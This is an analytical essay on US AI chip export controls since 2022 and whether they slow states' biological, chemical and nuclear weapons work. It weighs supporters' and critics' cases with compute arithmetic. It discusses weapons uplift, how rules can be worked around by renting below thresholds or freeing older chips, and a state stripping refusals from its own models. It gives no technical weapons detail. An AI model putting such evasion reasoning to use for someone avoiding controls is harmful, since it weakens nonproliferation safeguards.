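# AI chip export controls and states' ability to build weapons-relevant AI

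## What the controls cover and what counts as weapons-relevant AI

An export control requires a government license to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries, users or uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, at first for sales to China and, from late 2023, to a longer list of countries including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has justified the chip rules by citing China's military modernization, mass surveillance, and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

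BIS's first examples of such weapons were nuclear warheads and missiles, whose designers have used supercomputers for decades. Chip controls are less obviously relevant to biological and chemical weapons, which depend on laboratories, materials and trained people. The AI models that might help develop these weapons range from giant general-purpose systems to small specialized programs that need a tiny fraction of the computing power. It is therefore unclear whether withholding chips slows a state's work on these weapons or mainly makes it harder for the state to compete with American firms in general-purpose AI.

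### How an export control works

Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items by code number. Its first chip rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) created the codes 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. From here on, "controlled chip" means a chip powerful enough to need a license for China and other restricted destinations. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Entity List is a register of foreign organizations to which listed exports need a license, which BIS usually refuses.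 Other controls depend on how an item will be used. The 2022 rule requires a license for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, even where the same items could go to another Chinese buyer without one.

BIS reviews license applications under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means that the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means that either outcome is possible. The rules also apply outside the United States, because BIS claims authority over many foreign-made chips whose makers used American software or equipment. Since 2023, the license requirements have also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries, much as they cover the parent companies.

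Older controls on weapons of mass destruction generally applied to Americans only if they knew they were helping a foreign weapons program. In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that this test no longer worked well for China, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian firms and the defense industry, which makes it hard to tell what an item is for. A control on the item itself avoids this problem because the exporter needs a license whether the Chinese customer is a drug company or a missile institute.

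That breadth makes the control easier to apply but its effect on weapons harder to see. A refused license doesn't show that BIS suspected a weapons program. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* (2022) noted how far the approach departed from earlier practice, with the United States acting alone against one country to restrict essentially commercial goods several steps removed from any weapon. It also tied the rule to a speech in which Jake Sullivan, then the national security advisor, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies. That argument is about competition and doesn't depend on whether chips have helped anyone build a weapon.

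### Measuring chips and computing

BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models since 2023, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes, because chips run faster on shorter numbers. The H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same for both. The main threshold for a controlled chip is a TPP of 4,800, a little under a third of an H100's.

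BIS also adds up TPP across chips to describe whole data centers. Its newest rule has a threshold of 12 million for this "aggregate TPP", equivalent to roughly 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch.

TPP measures a chip's speed, while researchers measure the computing used to train a model by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. They write these totals as powers of ten, so 1e23 means 10 to the 23rd power. If a training run gets 40% of a chip's peak speed, a common rough assumption, a hundred H100s complete about 1e23 FLOP in thirty days. A thousand would take three days, and ten would take about ten months.

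If export controls leave a state with fewer chips, it needs more time to train the same model. The delay may be trivial for a small model, but ten chips would take centuries to train one that needs a thousand times more computing, so the controls would effectively deny the state that model.

### The rules since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China, with a presumption of denial for most applications, and for equipment to make such chips there. BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve calculations in the design and testing of weapons such as nuclear weapons, hypersonics and other missiles. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear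 explosive work.

BIS revised the rule in 2023. The 2022 version had set limits on a chip's processing power and on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, so a maker could avoid the control by slowing the connection. The revision replaced the connection test with one for "performance density" (total processing performance, or TPP, divided by the area of the chip) and extended the licensing to 43 countries (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). The first rule had treated chips mostly as tools for weapons designers' calculations. In the revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added that AI models trained on such chips could themselves improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction.

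The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The rule would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for allies, and it placed a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Its text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also set out a biological and chemical rationale in some detail, unlike the opening arguments of the earlier rules. Industry objected at once. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quoted an Nvidia vice president who said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration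 rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

The older controls on China stayed in force throughout, and BIS kept the weapons rationale. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS said in a policy statement the same month that training AI models for companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries is a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use.

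On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau. It did not ease licensing for Russia, Iran or North Korea. In November 2026 BIS tightened controls on remote access, the use of controlled chips in someone else's data center, usually by renting them. The new rule took effect on November 19 and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

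The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the products that earlier rules called AI chips. The change follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the same coverage as the old one and does not require agencies to revise earlier regulations, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains. The new term does not indicate how capable a system is.

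### Three kinds of model

In biology and chemistry, weapons-relevant AI is any model that could give a state's weapons program uplift, meaning a better chance of success, or faster success, than the program would have without the model. BIS has never defined this category tightly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told BIS in a public comment (CNAS 2024) that the bureau's list of worrying capabilities implied restricting a wide range of AI systems, and that the controls would benefit from a more explicit strategy. For biological and chemical weapons, the relevant systems fall into three kinds.

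A general frontier model is a large language model that is among the best available and can do many kinds of tasks. It answers questions, explains methods, writes software and increasingly operates other programs. A weapons program could use one for purposes ranging from scientific advice to office work.

A biological design tool is a specialized model that predicts or generates proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. These tools learn mainly from biological data, and most cannot hold a conversation or plan a project.

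Generative chemistry models propose small molecules that are predicted to have desired properties. Chemists use them together with toxicity-prediction models, which estimate how harmful a molecule is likely to be, so the two belong in the same category. Drug companies use toxicity predictions to discard dangerous candidates early, but someone could use the same predictions to select toxic molecules instead.

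The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has blurred the distinction between specialized tools and general language models. Its Diffusion Rule warned of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences that could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting help. Such data is typical of a specialized tool, while protocols and troubleshooting help are what a general language model offers. A single system may one day do both jobs well, but the distinction matters for chip controls because the two kinds need very different amounts of computing power. The warning is also about non-experts, but a state can hire experts. For a government that already employs microbiologists and chemists, AI provides uplift only if it helps them do more than they can with their existing tools.

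All three kinds go through the same two stages, training and inference. In training, as the Bureau of Industry and Security describes it, developers feed large quantities of data into a model whose outputs are at first meaningless, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or "weights", until the outputs improve. Training compute is all the computing used in this process. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or designs. Producing one answer takes very little computing compared with training, but a program that needs millions of answers can still use a lot.

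A trained model's weights are a computer file. A state that obtains the file, through the developer's publication or through theft, can skip training and needs chips only for inference. Chip controls can therefore affect a state's program during training or inference, but to very different degrees.

Some weapons research uses powerful computers but no AI. A physicist simulating an explosion, or a chemist simulating a molecule from physical laws, may use the same controlled chips without training an AI model. BIS's 2022 argument about nuclear weapons rests largely on this kind of computing.

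### The states in question

In its April 2024 report on whether countries keep their arms control commitments, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. It was less definite about Iran, which it judged had not given up the intention to do offensive research. It also pointed to Chinese research with possible weapons uses and said it could not establish whether China had ever eliminated an older program.

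The department's findings on chemical weapons cover a somewhat different set of states. It found Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and declined to certify that China was complying. The grounds varied, and in Myanmar's case they concerned a past program that it never declared. North Korea has not joined the convention, and the US government has long held that it has a chemical arsenal.

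The governments accused of current programs reject the charges. Russia cites the international inspectors who confirmed in 2017 that it had destroyed its declared chemical weapons stockpile, and it accuses the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. China says it honors both the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Iran points to Iraq's gas attacks on it in the 1980s and says it does not want chemical weapons. North Korea denies having chemical or biological weapons. But the Syrian government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 has promised to help inspectors destroy any weapons that remain.

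Outsiders can check little of this because the State Department publishes only part of the evidence for its conclusions. By its account, though, most of these programs began decades before any AI model could have helped, so chip controls might affect only how much further they get.

### Four possible effects

BIS describes the size of the intended effect only vaguely. In 2022 it wrote of "limiting" China's ability to obtain chips and develop AI, and in 2023 of "preventing or limiting" the further development of weapons of mass destruction. These verbs cover several possible claims, which require different evidence.

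An export control could deny a state a capability, meaning that the state cannot get it by any route while the control lasts. Showing this requires ruling out smuggled chips, rented chips, domestic chips and models that others have already trained. The control could delay the capability, and measuring the delay requires an estimate of when the state would otherwise have had it. It could make the capability more expensive or require more of engineers' time, though a government that wants a weapon badly enough may accept that. Or it could have no effect, because the work needs fewer chips than the state already owns.

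Each of these can happen at two points, where chips help to make or run models and where models may help to make weapons. A control can completely block a state's access to certain models and still not affect its weapons program, if lack of those models was never what held the program back. The effect on one state or one kind of model also doesn't carry over to another. The same rule might deny North Korea a frontier model of its own, delay China's by some months, and make no difference to a chemistry model that runs on a few ordinary processors.

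## The case that chip controls limit weapons work

Supporters of chip controls believe that a state short of advanced chips will get less weapons work done, or finish it later, than a state that can buy as many as it wants. The US government has made versions of this claim since 2022, though its explanation of how chips help weapons work has changed a good deal.

### What the government has claimed

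The concern at first was that chips could be used for weapons calculations. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that faster chips can handle the "data volumes and computational loads necessary to model nuclear explosions". Its opening argument mentions chemical and biological weapons only in a summary of an older law on Americans who assist foreign weapons programs.

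BIS added AI models to the argument in 2023, and in January 2025 it connected them to biology and chemistry. The clearest official statement is *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS's press release for the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS warned that improving models give ordinary people tools that once required specialized skills, and that malicious actors would use them for purposes including "the development of chemical or biological weapons". It also called large clusters of advanced chips necessary to train such models. The White House went further in a fact sheet from the same day, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It claimed that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American, for the kinds of harm it listed, which included weapons of mass destruction,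 cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It gave no example of a weapon that AI had helped to build.

BIS continued to cite weapons risks after the Diffusion Rule ended. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction" as the first threatening use of advanced models, followed by conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The phrase "more effective" fits a state that already has weapons of mass destruction better than one that is starting out. The bureau discusses the computing needed to run advanced models as well as to train them.

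In January 2026, ten months before that rule, Matt Pottinger linked chip sales to biological weapons more directly. Pottinger was deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term and opposes the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) told a House committee that the chips would enhance China's capabilities in ten military fields, including "biowarfare". He did not explain how the chips would help with biowarfare.

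Two days after BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department put new controls on certain biotechnology equipment, as VOA News' *US imposes export controls on biotech equipment over AI security concerns* (2025) reported. The department made a more specific argument about AI and biological weapons in this case, warning that China could use the equipment, together with AI, to help design new weapons, "possibly biological weapons" among them. So even officials who took the danger seriously did not treat chips as the only place to stop it.

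### From chips to weapons in four premises

These statements leave out most of the path from a chip to a weapon. To fill it in, a supporter needs four premises:

1. The most useful AI help for a weapons program comes from general frontier models.
2. Training such a model takes a large cluster of chips.
3. A large enough cluster requires controlled chips.
4. A state that is short of chips must ration them among military, commercial and research users.

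If all four are true, a shortage of chips leaves a country's weapons scientists with worse models, or with the same models later.

The case that general models matter for weapons work starts with their skill in biology. According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed within three months that their advanced models frequently exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, adds that some systems without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests. A state also has a reason to want its own model. American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor what customers ask, while a government that controls the developer can have the refusals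 removed.

But a model needs more than extensive knowledge of biology to help a weapons program. Lawfare judged that frontier models probably did not yet have the critical skills for weaponization.

Training the largest models in a practical time requires a large cluster. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with 1e26 FLOP or more. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to reach that threshold, and 1,000 H100s would take about eight years. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and they conclude that restricting chips substantially limits what a hostile group can do. But these benchmarks test general ability, so the correlation doesn't measure how much the extra computing would help someone make a weapon.

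Pottinger's evidence that a large cluster requires controlled chips is the weakness of the Chinese alternative. He quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, who estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. McGuire adds that Huawei is not making enough chips to compensate. In February 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). If the report is right, DeepSeek evaded the controls, but this also gives Pottinger's argument some support, because it suggests that DeepSeek had no equally good chips available in China.

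The premise about rationing has the least direct support. Pottinger does not state it, but he shows that Chinese companies feel a shortage. He quotes Lin Junyang, a senior AI scientist at Alibaba, who gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years because of the gap in computing. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, blamed limited production capacity.

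A government can give its weapons scientists priority over companies for scarce chips. If a biological weapons program needs only a few hundred chips, the shortage will fall on commercial users instead. Supporters of the controls can best reply that commercial developers build the general frontier models. If Alibaba lacks the chips to train a better model, the Chinese army can't use that model either. Rationing would then hold back weapons work by limiting the quality of the country's commercial models, except where weapons scientists need a lot of computing themselves, as they may for nuclear simulation.

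BIS's exemptions make rationing less severe. The November 2026 rule lets Chinese companies rent controlled chips abroad for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for a user, because BIS considers these less of a threat. A company that moves such work to a foreign data center frees chips at home for other uses. The H200 policy has a similar weakness. Applicants must confirm that the chips are not for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Buyers can keep that promise and still move civilian work onto the new chips, which frees older chips that the promise does not cover.

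### How far chips resemble uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends less on what any one model can do. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Governments have long tried to prevent the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons by controlling critical ingredients, such as fissile material and the chemicals used to make nerve agents. Chips are easier to control in this way than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Inspectors can count chips, and few companies can make good ones.

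Their proposal goes well beyond the current rules. Sellers would need a license naming the chips and their recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there, using tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. Unlike uranium, chips could also check their own location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country.

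The comparison with nuclear controls holds up well on supply. American companies design the leading chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the important parts, and the Netherlands and Japan supply machines that Pottinger says no other country can build. A few friendly governments can therefore restrict the flow, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates exports of nuclear material. Chips are even easier to control in one respect, because they become outdated. A state that smuggles in the best chips of 2026 will need newer ones within a few years to stay near the frontier, whereas enriched uranium remains usable indefinitely.

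Chips are much less like uranium in how they are used. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian buyers, and no government would let a university order a bomb's worth without a license. But hospitals, banks and universities all have ordinary reasons to want AI chips. The Diffusion Rule, the strictest chip rule BIS has written, would have let buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a license. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders were that small and described many of the buyers as "clearly innocuous". By the same arithmetic as before, 1,700 H100s can do about 1.7e24 FLOP in a month.

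Chips also have no equivalent of the minimum amount of fissile material a bomb requires, so a country with too few chips can still train a smaller model or take longer to train the one it wanted. The remote access rule also permits some training below its threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, although it counts linked data centers together, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A company that rented just under that amount for a year could do about a tenth of the computing needed to train a 1e26 model. That limit is a real obstacle to training a general frontier model, but it may not hinder training a specialized one.

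Chemical ingredients, which Hendrycks and colleagues also mention, are a closer match to AI chips than uranium is. Many have legitimate buyers, so exporting governments have to ask who wants them and why. But the Australia Group's member governments coordinate their controls on these chemicals, while the United States imposed the chip rules by itself. In 2022 BIS said it would replace the chip rules with multilateral controls if an international group adopted any.

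*Superintelligence Strategy* aims to stop "rogue actors", by which it means terrorist groups and small pariah states, whereas US rules mainly target China. The paper predicts that China will remain an AI power, and it recommends that Washington encourage Beijing to guard its own chips, as the United States once helped Russia secure Soviet nuclear material. It also says that American companies probably couldn't protect their model weights from the most capable states without crippling themselves. China might therefore steal a model that it lacked the chips to train. The uranium argument is a good reason to keep large clusters out of North Korea but a much weaker reason to withhold chips from China.

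### What a delay could buy

A control can be worthwhile even if the other side eventually gets the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" but value it because it gives governments time to prepare, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment.

A constant lag between China and the United States stays valuable as long as defenders use the time it gives them. Suppose China always gets each new generation of general models nine months after the United States. Each time China reaches a new level, American defenders have already had nine months with an equally good model, which they could have spent looking for treatments or improving disease surveillance.

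The benefit of a delay depends on how fast the defenses arrive. A government can buy a lot of masks in nine months, but it may not be able to test and administer a new vaccine in that time. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that defenses against engineered pathogens will lag behind the threats because cures take so long to develop. That lag makes a delay more desirable, but it also makes a delay of only a few months less useful. Delaying AI also does nothing about weapons that a state can already make without it.

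Some supporters think the lag will grow. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in January 2026 that because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). If he is right, withholding chips now could give defenders years of extra time later. However, Mast was talking about military competition with China, and a growing lead in AI would protect people from disease only if someone used it for that purpose.

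### What supporters should expect to see

If chip controls limit weapons work, weapons institutes should be trying to get controlled chips and having trouble doing so. There is some evidence that they are trying. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), the Washington research institute where Pottinger chairs the China program, summarized a New York Times report that China's military sought advanced Nvidia chips both before and after the controls began (FDD, 2026). The chips were for units that variously develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. This fits well with BIS's original argument about nuclear weapons. FDD's summary mentions no biological or chemical unit, and a similar report about one would be much stronger evidence for the claim about those weapons.

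Rationing should also leave evidence. Companies might lose computing time to military laboratories, or officials might draw up lists of who gets chips first. Complaints from Alibaba and Tencent show that chips are scarce, but they don't show whether any weapons scientists have gone without them.

Weapons programs are secret, so open research in the same fields may be the best available stand-in. If a lack of chips is holding Chinese biologists back, their largest models should be smaller than American ones or come out later, and the gap should narrow as H200s arrive. The argument would be weaker if Chinese laboratories kept pace in biology while Chinese companies fell behind in general-purpose AI. Supporters could answer that general-purpose models matter more, but they would then need to show that weapons scientists rely on those models for work that smaller tools can't do.

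## The case that chip controls mostly miss weapons work

Critics who doubt that chip controls hold back biological or chemical weapons make three arguments. The first is that specialized models take so little computing that no plausible chip control can stop a state from training and running them. The second is that weapons programs are held back by skills, materials, testing and secrecy, so computing is the wrong thing to restrict. The third, which Nvidia has made most loudly, is that the controls are mainly about commercial competition and end up strengthening Chinese chipmakers. A critic can accept any one of these and reject the others, so rebutting one may not answer the rest.

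### Models too small to control

Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues argued in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) that restricting computing is "unlikely to be effective" for many biological design tools. Their example was RoseTTAFold, a popular program that predicts protein structures. Training it took four weeks on eight Nvidia V100 chips, and they estimated that repeating the training would cost about $10,000. A V100's total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,000, less than half the main threshold for a controlled chip.

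A Chinese company can rent about 760 H100s without triggering the November 2026 rule on remote access. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could in principle do all of RoseTTAFold's training arithmetic in about twenty minutes.

RoseTTAFold dates from 2021, and some newer tools are much larger. But Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives reasons to doubt that chip controls would do much, regardless of how much computing any one model needs. Research groups in many countries build these tools, and anyone can download the vast majority of the leading ones, so a state may not need to train its own. The tools also vary so much that the amount of computing used to train one is a poor guide to its danger. A state without enough chips to build the largest biological model might still be able to build a smaller, more dangerous one.

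Chip controls have a similar weakness when general models are published. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), which appeared the month after the first chip rule, warned that hardware controls might not stop people from adapting a model that someone else had already trained. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on AI for military surveillance and targeting, proposes controlling training data instead. It argues that AI systems run on much the same chips and software as other computing, and that only their training data is distinctive. In biology, that would mean controlling certain pathogen datasets rather than chips.

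The best reply for supporters of the controls comes from Moulange and colleagues themselves, who accept that restricting the most advanced chips could curb dangerous general frontier models. If those are the models that would help a weapons program, the price of RoseTTAFold doesn't matter. Halstead adds that using the specialized tools takes scientific knowledge and programming skill, and that a general model might one day supply these by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results. A state without a good general model would then have the tools but no model to run them. This matters more for a state with few specialists than for China, which has many programmers.

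Biological models are growing, as supporters of chip controls can point out, but the models would have to grow a great deal more before a shortage of chips became a serious obstacle to a government. Halstead knew of three public models that seemed to exceed 1e23 FLOP and expected more to follow, but a hundred H100s can do that much computing in a month.

### Laboratory work as the bottleneck

A model produces text or a data file. To turn that into a weapon, a program's staff must make the substance, check that it works, produce enough of it and find a way to deliver it, all without outsiders noticing. If these steps are where states fail, having more or less computing power won't change the outcome.

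Researchers who worry about biological design tools accept part of this argument. Moulange and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were "significant technical difficulties" in manufacturing and delivering harmful biological agents. They expected misuse to come first from well-resourced groups such as state weapons programs, which are best placed to overcome those difficulties. Halstead notes that thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch without AI, so an attacker doesn't need biological design tools. This seems to conflict with the idea that laboratory skill is scarce. But making a known virus is only one part of making a weapon, and a state that can make one without AI doesn't need AI chips to do so.

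The need for testing is probably the strongest part of the laboratory argument. Halstead explains that checking whether a tool has produced a valid new design could require difficult and highly dangerous experiments. He was writing about people who test AI tools for safety, but a weapons institute would face the same problem. If its laboratory can test only fifty designs a year, a model that proposes five thousand candidates instead of five hundred helps little unless its best fifty are also much better.

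Secrecy slows all of this. A government that denies having a weapons program must hide any it has. The program's managers can't recruit openly and may have to buy equipment discreetly, and its scientists can't publish their results for others to check. Extra computing power does little to solve these problems.

The argument about laboratory work doesn't depend on useful models needing few chips to train. Suppose that the only model useful to a weapons program took 100,000 H100s to train. The argument that useful models need few chips would be false, and chip controls might well keep that model out of a state's hands. But if the state's scientists couldn't make or test what the model designed, losing it wouldn't delay the weapon. Alternatively, a model trained on few chips might remove the need for much of the laboratory work, in which case computing would matter a great deal but chip controls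 still wouldn't help.

One reply is that the laboratory bottleneck is easing. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons have fallen sharply for nearly a century. A better reply is that AI can save laboratory work, since Moulange and colleagues argue that accurate predictions reduce the time, resources and expertise that experiments require. A program short of laboratory time would benefit most from a tool that helped it avoid failed experiments, so a shortage of laboratories could make computing more valuable.

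This reply creates a problem for supporters of chip controls, though, because the accurate predictions come from specialized tools, the models that chip controls are least able to reach. Supporters would have a stronger case if they showed that general frontier models help with the practical work, but the evidence they usually cite for this is about amateurs. CSIS reported assessments that language models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Moulange and colleagues repeat biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink's speculation that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo might have got further with a language model to troubleshoot its laboratory work. A government can hire better scientists than Aum had, so the same model might help it less.

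### Commercial competition and backfire

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued against the controls for years. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" that had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development" (Semafor). A month later he said that the controls were not achieving their goals and that such goals should be "well-articulated and tested over time" (Fortune, 2025). That demand is reasonable, because BIS has described the effect it wants only vaguely.

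Huang had an obvious interest in the outcome. Customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, or roughly 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 26, 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). He resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to an executive who had led a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, the Associated Press reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* cautions that the reported relationship doesn't establish that he broke export rules. The case against the controls doesn't depend on his reputation, because people outside Nvidia make it too.

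Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the Asia Society who also works for a consulting firm, makes the fullest version of this case in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He argues that the controls look mostly or entirely designed to slow China's economic development. He points out that the government did no cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rule, and he asks what exactly the rule has slowed. He contrasts it with older controls on weapons of mass destruction, which he thinks had clear definitions and even clearer goals.

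Triolo argues that the controls backfire by helping China build its own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips buys Huawei's instead. Huawei gains revenue and experience, Chinese programmers learn to write software for its chips, and Nvidia has less money for research. Controls on chipmaking machines have the same effect, and Triolo describes every Chinese factory that can't buy foreign machines as an "incubator" for Chinese toolmakers. Eventually China has its own supply of good chips, and the United States can no longer withhold them from anyone. Triolo does not discuss biological weapons, but his argument would apply to them. The controls might leave a Chinese weapons institute with fewer chips in 2026 but more in 2032 than it would have had without them.

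Huang also denied that the controls limit China's military in the meantime. He argued in July 2025 that the military didn't need Nvidia's chips because China already had plenty of computing power. He added that it couldn't rely on them because Washington could cut off the supply at any time (reported by TechSpot). But a government that fears being cut off has the same reason to keep its companies from depending on Nvidia. Triolo thinks this happened in 2025, when Beijing probably told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 after American officials talked of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

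A direct reply to Triolo, also published by Asia Society, points out that China has sought self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, eight years before the controls, and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. On this view, the controls didn't create China's ambition but did make Chinese companies use worse chips during an important period, as intended. The reply also describes how Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, had to cap new sign-ups for a coding product because it lacked computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Huang's later claim, in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, that China wasn't short of chips.

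Selling chips to China would address the backfire argument only if it made China less determined to build its own. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) judged that the decision to sell Nvidia's H200s would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's push for self-sufficiency. If they are right, China would get computing power now and its own chips later. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the conditions on H200 sales will not stop China's military or intelligence services from using the chips. FDD notes that the Commerce Department authorized sales of the same chip model that parts of China's defense industry had requested.

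The backfire argument and its rebuttal could both be partly right, since a policy can cause a shortage now and a surplus later. Changing course repeatedly may be the worst option, because it gives China a lasting reason to build its own chips without keeping it short of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial".

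Triolo also complains that the controls have made it harder for the United States to see what China is doing. He cites the rules that made American firms withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories, which left the industry knowing much less about them. This is a real loss, but it concerns how China makes chips rather than how anyone uses them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no way to verify who is using a chip after its sale, or for what. Nvidia might know that a Chinese university had bought its chips without knowing whether the university was using them to model proteins for a vaccine or a weapon.

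Supporters of the controls have better ways to find out how chips are used than selling more of them. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* suggests renting foreign customers chips in American data centers, where the owner keeps the hardware. Under the new remote access rule, exporters are also expected to keep records of a foreign data center's checks on its customers, including whether they are ultimately Chinese-owned, according to the National Law Review. Asia Society's reply to Triolo favors technology that would confirm where a chip is. These measures would reveal more about customers and locations than about the work done on the chips, which matters most for weapons.

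Supporters can also accept all of the critics' claims about biological weapons and still defend the controls. Feith (2026), who called for stronger rules in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, based his case on economic growth, military affairs, cyber capabilities and competition with China. One supporter told The Cipher Brief that the controls impose "a large differential cost on China's AI development" even with the current level of smuggling. If this slows nuclear simulations or cyberattacks, it could justify the controls even if they never prevent a biological weapon. If the real aim is competition, critics still have to show that it is a bad one. But supporters who take this position should stop citing biological weapons as a reason for the controls, and governments shouldn't count the controls as protection against such weapons.

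### Where the two cases part

The basic disagreement between supporters and critics of the weapons rationale is over how much computing power the relevant models need. If a few hundred ordinary chips can train any useful biological or chemical model, even a poor state can probably afford to train one. But the case for withholding chips applies to these models too if the useful ones grow as large as general frontier models.

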